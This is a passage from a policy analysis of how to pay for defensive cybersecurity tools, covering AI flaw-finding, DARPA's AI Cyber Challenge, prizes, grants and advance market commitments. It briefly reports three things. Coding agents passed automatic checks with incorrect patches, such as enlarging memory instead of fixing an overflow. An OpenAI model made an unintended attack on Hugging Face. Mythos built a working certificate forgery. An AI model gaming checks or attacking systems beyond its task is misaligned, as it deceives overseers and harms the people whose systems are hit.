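VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used two of them. That low number doesn't tell us much, because the flaws may have been unimportant or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the program.

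In May Anthropic reported that business customers using its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those firms were fixing their own code with paid staff, while the open-source projects had patched 97 flaws. Some of the 2,100 may have been trivial, and no outside reviewer checked them. Even so, firms with the same kind of tool and more money fixed flaws many times faster, as one would expect from the third cause of underinvestment.

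### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can show that code has no flaws of a particular kind, which finding and patching flaws one at a time cannot do. A programmer states a property, such as "this code never writes outside its own memory", and constructs a mathematical proof that it holds for every permitted input. A simple, trusted program then checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification used to cost too much for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. As late as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at MIT (Yao, 2026), described verified code as too expensive for most production use. But software companies were already bringing the cost down. In April, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) described an automated system at GitHub that had proved over 1,200 theorems about three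 real codebases and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

In October Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, which no human team would have written by hand (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

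The guarantees are narrow. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of processor and operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They establish that the code will not crash or misuse memory, but this does not rule out other kinds of flaws. For example, one of the critical flaws on Anthropic's dashboard let an outsider gain administrator powers in the chat program Rocket.Chat by skipping the login.

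Proofs would help buyers who cannot judge quality, because a customer can check a proof without trusting the supplier. But the spillover problem is severe, since everyone who uses a free library gains from its proof and no single user has much reason to pay for it. The 123 libraries have proofs because Anthropic could afford the work and chose to do it. This is evidence against chronic underfunding, but such funding depends on the continued interest of a few companies.

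### The same skill serves attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and confirming that it is real. When Mythos examined wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, it developed a working way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A criminal could have used it to impersonate a bank. Anthropic reported the flaw, and wolfSSL's developers fixed it. Even an attempt to prove that code is correct can help either side, because the point where the proof fails may reveal a bug.

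After finding a software vulnerability, an attacker chooses a target, breaks in and hides, while a defender writes a patch that breaks nothing else, publishes it, and persuades thousands of organizations to install it.

Pentagon money goes mainly to these later stages. Twenty automates operations against foreign networks, and Griffin's agents respond to intruders on the Army's own networks. The underlying skill comes from general training in writing and understanding code, which businesses pay for, and some skill at attacking seems to come with it. Mythos, which Anthropic built without any known military order, was the strongest model on two new tests of how well AI turns flaws into working exploits. In August, Army officials discussed an unintended attack by an OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face, and one of them called it a "reality check".

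General models would probably keep improving at finding flaws even if the Pentagon stopped buying offensive tools. A buyer that wanted to favor defense would have more influence by paying for the stages that only defenders need.

### Patching is now the bottleneck

Most of the available evidence on patching speed concerns flaws that are already public. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

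*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), written by the head of a small advisory firm, examines 1,656 flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers have used. Confirmation that attackers had used a flaw came within 30 days of its publication, or before it, in 31 percent of cases, and took more than a year in 47 percent. The long delays are probably overstated, since the government started the list in 2021 and added many old flaws to it. The short delays are more worrying, because about a third of these flaws were in use before a typical organization would have been halfway to patching them.

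Another figure can make firms look slower to fix flaws than they are. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that, across 1,293 firms studied by the security company Detectify, 86 to 97 percent of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. A count of open flaws leaves out the ones that firms fixed quickly. A firm that discovers ten flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth would have about 38 open flaws after three years, and 33 of them, or 87 percent, would be over 90 days old. Such a backlog is still dangerous.

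AI makes slow patching more dangerous. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, and Army officials report that even unskilled attackers now use AI to probe networks. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If AI lets maintainers publish patches faster than hospitals install them, hospitals could be less safe for a time.

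More money for finding flaws would prevent little loss at present, at least in open-source software, where thousands of reports are already waiting. The money would do more good if it paid people to check those reports and write fixes, and helped poorer organizations install them. Choosing which flaws to fix first would also help. In a Microsoft study, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of published flaws, so a water utility with one technician could avoid much of its risk by fixing the right few.

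AI may loosen some of these limits. Claude wrote patches for some of the libraries before proving them safe, and a maintainer who receives a tested fix with the report has less to do. Installation will probably change more slowly, because a hospital, for example, has to test an update with its medical equipment and find an hour when it can switch the system off.

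## Prizes for defensive tools

Few customers pay for patches to software that nobody owns. DARPA has twice offered prizes for programs that write patches without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025.

A prize sponsor publishes a test, lets teams attempt it at their own expense and pays the ones that do best. Under a research contract, the sponsor picks a firm first and pays for its work whether or not it succeeds. A prize sponsor doesn't have to judge in advance which firm or method is most promising. Because the entrants bear the risk of failure, the prize has to be large enough to cover the losers' attempts as well as the winner's.

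In the earlier example, the defensive tool for hospitals and utilities lost its developer $8 million on average. A $20 million prize would add $10 million to the expected income of a firm with an even chance of winning, leaving an expected profit of $2 million. With four equal entrants, each firm's chance of winning falls to 25 percent, and the prize would have to exceed $32 million to attract all four, even if their chances of selling the tool stayed the same.

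### Cash or a follow-on contract

A buyer can also reward an inventor with the contract to supply the finished product, which is the Pentagon's usual method. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) works out how a buyer should combine prizes and contracts. In the model, the buyer cannot see how hard a firm works on its research but can see how valuable the resulting idea is. Several firms, including the inventor, could then carry out the idea, and each knows its own cost, θ, while the buyer does not.

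If the buyer knew each firm's costs, cash would be the better reward, because the buyer could pay the inventor for a valuable idea and give the work to the cheapest firm. When costs are private, whichever firm gets the work keeps some profit that the buyer cannot bargain away. That profit is more useful if it goes to the inventor, because the prospect of earning it also encourages research.

The buyer should therefore compare firms by adjusted cost. It counts an ordinary firm's cost as θ + m, where m allows for the hidden profit, and the inventor's as

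θ + (1 − β)m,

where β is what the buyer gains, through greater research effort, from each dollar it promises for an idea of that value. A very good idea is a sign of effort, so β is high, and a poor idea can make it negative. Suppose m is $2 million, the inventor's cost is $7 million and a rival's is $6 million, which counts as $8 million. If β is 0.25, the inventor's cost counts as $8.5 million and the rival gets the work. If β is 0.75, it counts as $7.5 million and the inventor gets the work despite being more expensive. Once β passes 1, the buyer counts the inventor's true cost and adds a cash prize, because the contract alone is too small a reward.

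In this model, the contract is the main reward and cash only supplements it. Che and colleagues also find that a buyer dealing with several inventors should never split the cash among them.

The result suits weapons and large software systems, which still need a supplier after development, and the developer usually has an advantage in that role. It fits free defensive tools less well because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A contract to supply them is therefore worth little, and cash has to provide most of the reward. This is consistent with the model, in which the case for cash grows stronger as suppliers' hidden profits shrink.

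### How many entrants, and how much to leave them

Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, studied the Pentagon's SBIR program, a three-round contest. According to a summary from Microeconomic Insights, about 40 percent of first-round firms in the Navy's version go on to build a prototype, and at most one gets a contract to deliver the product.

Outsiders cannot see what a product was worth to the Navy, so Bhattacharya inferred it from what the Navy and the firms chose to do. A $10 million delivery contract implies that the firm could deliver the product for less than $10 million and that the Navy valued it at more. A firm that spends heavily on its prototype presumably expects a valuable result.

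By these estimates, firms keep about half of the surplus, which is the product's value minus the cost of delivering it. Raising their share to 61 percent would increase the program's total benefit by about 11 percent. Admitting more firms to the later rounds would increase it by 25 percent, and requiring firms to share their first-round breakthroughs with competitors would increase it by 47 percent.

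Late entrants are valuable because much of the uncertainty remains after the first round. If each prototype had a 30 percent chance of working, two would give the Navy a 51 percent chance of a usable product and three would give it 66 percent. The gain is smaller in practice because firms spend less when they have more rivals.

The Pentagon has little reason to make these changes. Its share of the benefit would be largest if it left firms only 34 percent of the surplus and halved the competition. The Navy has never tried the alternatives, so these figures depend on a model that assumes firms choose their research spending well. But the conflict between the buyer's interest and the public's is plausible, and the same conflict produces hold-up. A sponsor that pays for a tool other people will use has less to gain from bargaining hard.

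### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. The agencies asked for "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair software flaws on their own, and tested them on open-source projects written in C and Java. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven best. The final a year later ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of the teams and the organizers. The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects, including curl. They wrote most of the flaws for the contest so that no model could have seen the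 answers in training.

| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail, which proves the flaw is real | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated security warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate systems also lost 6 percent of their score on a task where half of their submissions were right, and 13 percent where 40 percent were. A patch was worth three times as much as proof of a flaw, so a team had to be good at repair to win. This counters the objection that research on finding flaws helps attackers as much as defenders. In the 2016 challenge, by contrast, the systems had to exploit flaws as well as patch them.

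Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and the security firm Theori won $1.5 million for third. Together with the semifinal awards, these prizes came to $22.5 million. Woeste puts the total pot at $30.5 million in *Hack to the Future*.

AI companies contributed too. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models, which came to $50,000 per finalist. They also gave technical support, and Microsoft supplied experts and cloud credits.

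### What the systems found and fixed

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal. Some accounts give 77 and 61 percent for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total. No single system did as well as the group. *PatchIsland*, a paper on the winning team's patching software, reports that the software fixed 31 of 43 flaws in the final.

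The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and 12, and Woeste says engineers eventually reproduced 27. Some of the 27 were not security problems. For example, users of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, are warned to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so an input that merely causes an error does not count as a flaw there.

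DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per successful submission, and that the teams spent $359,000 altogether, $82,000 of it on AI models. Those figures imply roughly 2,400 successes in a contest with 63 planted flaws, so the count probably includes many submissions about the same flaw. The total spending comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that somebody patched. That overstates the cost of patching a flaw, since the systems duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws, but $152 understates it. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

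Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Several systems broke down partway through, possibly because one task, the network-analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori's system outscored Trail of Bits' before the penalty for inaccurate submissions dropped it to third.

To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple methods on them in the laboratory. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs to see which make it fail, exposed 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, correctly patched 33 using a model from early 2025. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied such methods in the real contest would have finished in the top three. The prize therefore rewarded dependable engineering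 more than new ideas, which may suit a tool that has to run unattended.

### After the contest

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that the rules required finalists to release their systems as open source. All seven did. But more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), who include members of the winning team, found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Every system was built for the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers shut down afterward. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new project without its original cloud environment.

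Chin and colleagues' solution was OSS-CRS, a framework that lets these systems run on an ordinary machine and caps what they can spend on AI models. The cap matters to volunteers because a system without one can cost more than $1,000 an hour. The team moved the winning system to the framework and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over hosting the framework in April, and that the team had by then found 25 flaws in 16 projects.

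Two other finalists have kept using their systems. Woeste reports that the FuzzingBrain team found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The 42-b3yond-6ug team found 12 related to the Linux kernel and ten elsewhere. With Team Atlanta's 25, the three teams' total is 109, compared with more than 5,000 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November. Maintainers had patched 58 percent of FuzzingBrain's flaws and 12 percent of Anthropic's, perhaps because they can handle a small batch of reports more easily.

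Nearly all published uses of these systems are by the teams that built them. There is little public evidence of hospitals or utilities running them, though they might benefit unknowingly from fixes to software they already use.

### Whether general models have overtaken the winners

In February 2026 members of the winning team tested general programming agents on the contest's 63 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that the best agents correctly patched about 45, slightly more than all seven finalists had patched together. The agents had an easier task, because they were given an input that triggered each flaw and did not have to find the flaw themselves. Even so, six months after the prizes, a product that anyone could buy was patching flaws, the most valuable part of the contest, about as well as the specialized systems.

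*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared designs on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. Claude Code fixed 16 and the best specialized design fixed 13, though Claude Code used far more computing. Results in *Prism* (2026) favor specialization. Its system repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, a success rate at least 27 percentage points higher than those of the systems its developers compared it with.

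Newer models seem to have more trouble finding flaws than fixing them. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of 920 tasks, finding flaws was the main bottleneck for the models tested. Open-source software still has a backlog, though, because people have to check the patches.

Scores on known flaws may also overstate what the models can do. *PatchBench* (2026), which tested commercial agents alongside leading systems from the challenge, warns that models can memorize published security patches. DARPA avoided this problem by planting new flaws, but that works less well once the answers are published and enter training data.

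The specialized systems have probably lost most of their lead in writing patches, and general models have improved a great deal since February. The test itself seems to have lasted better. Researchers now use the software flaws from the contest to compare tools, and Zhang and colleagues expect the contest's methods of combining models with conventional analysis to carry over to stronger models. DARPA would have found it harder to get such a benchmark from a single research contract, because the records of seven rival teams showed which tasks were difficult and why.

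### ForAllSecure

The winner of the 2016 challenge has had more time to find customers. DARPA built a simplified operating system for that contest, and the competing programs attacked and defended software written for it. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the top scorer. Mayhem won $2 million and became the first machine to enter the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference, where it finished last against human teams.

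Nobody outside the contest used DARPA's operating system, so ForAllSecure had to adapt its winning program, Mayhem, to test ordinary software before it could earn money from it. It tried out the adapted version with the Defense Innovation Unit, and in 2020 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $45 million. It also sold Mayhem to private companies. In November 2025 the business was bought by Bugcrowd, which organizes outside researchers to look for flaws in clients' software.

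The Pentagon contract was worth up to 22 times the prize, which fits Che and colleagues' view that cash should be the smaller reward. But the Pentagon had not promised the contract. The company had to survive four years between winning the contest and receiving a large order, which a firm with less patient investors might not have done. One success is also weak evidence of how often winners find customers. Mayhem suited the Pentagon because the armed forces have a great deal of their own software to test, and a tool built for small hospitals would not have the same appeal.

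### Where prizes fall short

A prize sponsor has to define success before anyone has built the product, and a poor definition rewards the wrong thing. In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which penalized teams that were good at repair but weak at discovery. DARPA was able to fix this because it had planned two rounds, and in the final it checked patches against the proofs submitted by all the teams.

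Some requirements are hard to test automatically. In Team Atlanta's experiment, a patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, passed its existing tests and no longer crashed. The researchers read all 630 patches and found that 20 to 40 percent of those that passed were wrong, depending on the agent. Some agents enlarged a block of memory to stop an overflow instead of correcting the miscalculation that caused it. A prize that relied only on automatic checks would pay for such patches, so the sponsor has to budget for experts to review the patches.

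Entrants also design their systems around what the contest rewards. The clearest example is the finalists' dependence on the contest's cloud, since teams gained nothing in 2025 from making their systems easy for others to install. A sponsor could award points for ease of installation by having someone outside the team install the system on a single computer. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with limited resources for the same reason.

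Financing is especially a problem for small firms. The $22.5 million in awards averages about $540,000 for each of the 42 entrants. Five engineers at $200,000 a year would cost $2 million over two years, so the average entrant could expect a loss unless it valued the publicity or the research itself. Universities often do, but they need cash too. Arizona State University describes its team waiting to learn whether it would win the $2 million that would let it continue.

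DARPA dealt with this by paying most of the money early. The semifinal awards came to $14 million, or 62 percent of the $22.5 million, and each finalist received its share regardless of how it performed in the final. This made the awards part prize and part research grant. That weakens the incentive to win, but under a pure winner-takes-all prize, only teams with rich backers would have competed.

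### Which shortages a prize can fix

Prizes deal best with losses that fall on others. A sponsor can pay a developer to secure a free software library when no single user would, and require that the result be free, because the developer no longer needs customers to recover its costs. But a prize funds a single piece of development, and security software needs constant updating as attackers and AI models change. The sponsor would have to repeat the prize to fund those updates.

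Prizes also help buyers who cannot judge quality, because a public test on hidden flaws is much harder to fake than a sales brochure. But the ranking can mislead, since a hospital using it to choose among the finalists' systems in 2025 would have learned mostly which one had stayed running for six days. Results would be more useful to buyers if they showed each part of the test separately, including the number of wrong patches.

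Organizations with no money gain the least, because a free tool still costs something to run and a prize for building it does not pay the people who check and install its patches. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists that integrated their systems into software used in critical infrastructure, about 6 percent of what the teams had already won for building the systems.

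## Purchase commitments, grants and pooled buying for defensive tools

A prize can pay for a defensive tool that no hospital ever installs. Other ways of paying do more to get a tool into use, and the two-tool example shows how much they would have to offer. In that example, a firm expected to gain $10 million from an offensive tool for the Pentagon and to lose $8 million on a defensive tool for 400 hospitals and utilities. The defensive tool would match the offensive one if it earned another $30 million whenever it succeeded:

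0.6 × ($20 million + $30 million) − $20 million = +$10 million

A funder that only wants somebody to build the tool could pay less, because a firm with no offensive project to give up would break even if it received an extra $13.3 million on success. The remaining $16.7 million is the cost of outbidding the Pentagon for the same engineers.

### Three ways to pay

The funder could offer the $30 million as a prize for passing a technical test, pay the developer $75,000 for each of the 400 buyers that adopts the tool, or give the developer an $18 million grant at the start. The funder would have to pay under the first two designs only 60 percent of the time, so all three cost $18 million on average.

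| | $30 million prize | $75,000 per adopting buyer | $18 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's loss if the tool fails | $20 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Public cost if the tool fails | Nothing | Nothing | $18 million |
| Public cost if it works but only 200 buyers adopt it | $30 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Lowest chance of success at which a firm would take part | 40% | 40% | 10% |
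| What the funder must be able to judge | Whether the tool passes the test | Whether buyers really use it | Whether the firm is capable and does the work |

Grants attract weak projects. A firm that privately estimates a 20 percent chance of success would expect to make $2 million with the grant and to lose $10 million by pursuing the prize. The funder also has to supervise the work, because a firm that already has its $18 million would spend $20 million to build the tool and bring in $12 million on average. Without an obligation to build, it would keep the money and stop.

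Only the per-buyer payment depends on use, but it leaves the firm with the risk that hospitals are slow to buy. A firm that expected 200 buyers would lose $5 million on average and would want a larger payment before it started.

*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder 2026, preliminary draft) compares grants with payments for success when firms know their own costs and chances of success and the funder does not. A grant screens out only firms with high costs, while a payment for success also screens out firms that will probably fail. The cheapest scheme therefore almost always includes some payment for success, and often a grant too. A grant alone works better than a payment for success alone when few firms could do the work or the funder needs near certainty of success, because no payment is large enough to attract firms with very poor chances.

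The model assumes that every firm can raise the money to enter, but many small security firms cannot. A $9 million grant with a $15 million prize also costs $18 million on average. The firm would risk $11 million of its own money, and would stay out if its chance of success were below 31 percent.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to pay a set amount per unit for a product that meets a standard and attracts users. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for vaccines against malaria and other diseases of poor countries. It was first tried on a large scale for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

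Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to an advance market commitment for vaccines, which Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the program, describe its terms in *Advance Market Commitments*. Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised X million doses a year earned X/200 of the fund.

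GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, so each earned 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose on about the first 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract. Each firm then had to supply the rest at the capped price. Tying the money to promised capacity mattered because, under a plain subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

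By 2016 countries were receiving more than 160 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has immunized more than 150 million children in total and saved 700,000 lives. It might have reached many of the same children without the purchase commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, the researchers compared the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. One comparison vaccine is thin evidence, and the researchers concede that they have no valid counterfactual.

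The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the program mostly enriched two companies. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 but poor countries couldn't afford it. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. The first manufacturer from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India, won a share only in 2020.

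Gavi's own final evaluation supports much of this. The evaluators found little price competition and no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines, but they concluded that it increased supply and probably raised coverage. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) also finds that the commitment sped up deployment but had limited effect on research, though it adds that $1.5 billion may have been too little to influence research.

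It is less clear whether $3.50 was too much. Both firms kept selling when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less at the start. But Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was still the better offer if there was even a 4 percent chance that the firms would refuse $2, because a refusal would have led to so many deaths. The same reasoning supports paying generously for a defensive tool that prevents far more damage than it costs.

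### Specifying software that has to change

The pneumococcal program is an imperfect guide to software because its best-supported effect was to expand factory capacity. Vaccine makers needed a reason to build plants, but a software firm can copy its product for almost nothing. A purchase commitment for a defensive tool would have to lead to its invention, where the vaccine evidence is weakest, or its installation, which is limited by the number of people available to do the work.

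The contract also has to be able to describe the tool. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, suggest that a funder ask whether it can describe the work, define a successful solution and identify the best performers. Payment for success requires a clear definition of success, because a funder with a vague target can claim that the product fell short and refuse to pay, and the hold-up problem returns. They contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness" with a vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two groups of coronaviruses. "Protect hospitals from hackers" is vague in the same way as the pandemic goal.

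Even a precise target fails when the technology isn't ready. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of ethanol from corn and from the fibrous parts of plants. Producers already knew how to make corn ethanol and met the schedule, but ethanol from plant fiber still needed scientific advances and fell far short. A purchase commitment is therefore a better fit for tools that help hospitals install patches than for tools that would make all hospital software provably secure.

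Security software also has to keep changing, so the funder could spread the $75,000 per buyer over three years. It would pay each $25,000 only if the buyer still used the tool and the tool passed a new test on flaws its developer had never seen. The yearly test would cost money, as DARPA found when it planted flaws for the AI Cyber Challenge, and firms would want a somewhat larger total if they had to wait three years to receive it all.

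The contract could also require a machine-checked proof that a library never misuses memory, a standard that doesn't change over time. The developer would need to redo the proof whenever the code changes, so payment could depend on keeping it current. This would work for software libraries but hardly for an intrusion detection tool, because what it must detect changes as intruders change their methods.

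Ordinary military contracts have not solved this problem either. *A New Path Forward*, an analysis of how the military buys AI software, finds that permanent licenses allow few updates and that subscriptions conflict with funding rules.

Purchase commitments can also be used for weapons, so they do not by themselves favor defensive tools. An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes that the Pentagon promise to buy, for example, ten thousand drones that meet modest standards for range, payload and reliability, and pay more for better ones. If a similar promise raised the chance of selling the offensive tool in the example from 25 to 35 percent, the firm would expect $22 million from that tool. To match it, the defensive tool would need another $50 million on success instead of $30 million.

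### Pooled buying

Hospitals and utilities could try to make the commitment themselves. In the example, a group of them could promise, before development starts, to pay a margin of $125,000 each, the original $50,000 plus the missing $75,000. That would be rational for a member if the tool saved its own budget more than the full price. Each member would prefer to stay out, let the others pay for development and buy the tool later at a lower price. The group could guard against this with a contract that takes effect only when enough members sign. Here it would need 267, because

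0.6 × 267 × $125,000 ≈ $20 million,

which just covers the cost of development.

Pooled buying helped Gavi get pneumococcal vaccine for $2.90 a dose, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US government paid $137. The price cap in the purchase commitment and the companies' willingness to charge poor countries less also contributed to the discount.

COVAX, which tried to buy COVID-19 vaccines for all countries together, did worse. Nunes (2025) reports in *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised* that it delivered about 1.2 billion of a planned two billion doses, hampered by late funding, short supply and competing political interests. The poorest countries benefited most, but a pool loses much of its purpose when its richest potential members make their own deals, as the United States did. A cybersecurity pool of allied states or hospital groups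 would run the same risk, since large hospital chains can bargain alone.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) already gives thousands of American state and local organizations threat warnings, help responding to attacks and other shared defenses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. It could also test products for buyers who cannot judge them themselves. But if a pool chose one product for everyone, a single flaw in it would expose every member at once.

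### The risk of another dominant buyer

A pool of buyers large enough to support a market also has enough bargaining power to push prices down. Suppose the 400 buyers combine but promise nothing until the tool is finished. By then the firm has spent its $20 million, and the pool bargains the firm's margin down from $50,000 to $25,000. The firm's expected loss grows from $8 million to $14 million, so pooling makes it less likely to build the tool.

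Governments do bargain this way, and the Center for Global Development counts the practice among the reasons markets neglect useful inventions. By its account, buyers paid $6 to $40 for each course of COVID-19 vaccine, when the capacity to make a course was worth an estimated $5,800 to the world. A dominant civilian buyer could also narrow what firms try, as detailed topics seem to have done at the Air Force, or steer them towards established products, which the German study associates with public purchasing.

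A buyer's power over its suppliers depends on how the program is designed. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the commitment as a remedy for hold-up, since the funder fixes its payment before the firm invests. A fund that added $75,000 to each sale and let every hospital choose its own supplier would have no say over which tool wins. A central agency that bought one tool for all hospitals would have nearly as much power over its suppliers as the Pentagon has over makers of offensive tools, though less over firms that also sell to banks.

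Keeping several suppliers makes the agency less dependent on any one of them. But if a fund reserves money for later entrants, the first firm expects a smaller reward, and Kremer and colleagues warn that this can greatly raise the total cost of getting a difficult product invented. For a patching tool that several firms could already build, the extra cost is probably worth paying.

### Open calls reserved for defensive tools

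The Air Force's open topics raised firms' chances of winning contracts and venture capital, and an agency could run the same kind of competition for defensive tools only. Firms could propose any product, and the agency would reject those whose main use is breaking into systems. At the Air Force's first-stage award of $50,000, the $18 million in the example would fund 360 firms, so officials would not have to rely on one.

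OpenAI's grant program for defensive tools offered $1 million in increments of $10,000. It preferred practical tools, excluded offensive projects, and asked that results be licensed for the widest public benefit. The money could fund at most a hundred recipients, and the program was too small to show whether the exclusion changed what anyone built.

Small grants have helped produce widely used software outside the Pentagon. Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, has supported the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group for four years, including $100,000 for 2026. The group rewrites old programs in languages that prevent memory errors. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that the group's replacement for sudo, which controls administrator powers on many computers, has become a default. Newmark was one of several funders. Weber-Mendez and Gran work for the group,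 but outsiders can easily confirm this kind of adoption.

A grant call reserved for defensive tools would probably face two problems. Tools that find flaws help both attackers and defenders, so applicants could describe offensive research as defensive, and officials would have to favor patches, proofs and installation. The harder problem is finding customers after the award. Air Force winners could look elsewhere in a very large military, but a firm with a good tool for rural clinics would finish its prototype and find that its buyers had no budget. The government would therefore need to back the call with a purchase commitment or vouchers.

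### Guaranteed follow-on contracts

The Pentagon's research contracts often carry an unwritten expectation of later purchases, which a purchase guarantee would put in writing. In Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine. Its orders with all companies totaled $29.2 billion. The first vaccine received emergency authorization in December 2020, seven months after the program began.

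Nagar and colleagues are cautious about crediting the guarantees. The companies already knew there was demand for a vaccine, and publicly funded scientists had spent decades on the underlying methods. A patching tool for water utilities lacks such an obvious market, so a guarantee might make more difference to its developer. The developer also has less public research specific to the tool to build on, although general AI models may fill that gap.

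The Pentagon is mostly making follow-on contracts easier without promising them. In August 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit began its Bridge Program, which helps commercial firms get from a prototype to wide military use. Vincent (2026) reports in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the unit will sponsor security clearances for approved start-ups for more than a year, so they can hear what the military needs before they win a large contract. Officials say a faster process already clears companies in a fifth to a sixth of the time. This lowers start-ups' costs, which helps makers of offensive tools at least as much as makers of defensive ones.

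A real guarantee would be hard to give, partly because an official who promises to buy a tool before seeing it may be stuck with a poor one. Setting a performance threshold in advance and having an outsider test the tool against it would deal with that risk. The money would also have to be held where Congress cannot easily take it back, such as in a trust fund. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment kept their money in trust at the World Bank, and the Center for Global Development wants a permanent "AMC bank" to do the same for other commitments.

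### Vouchers for poor buyers

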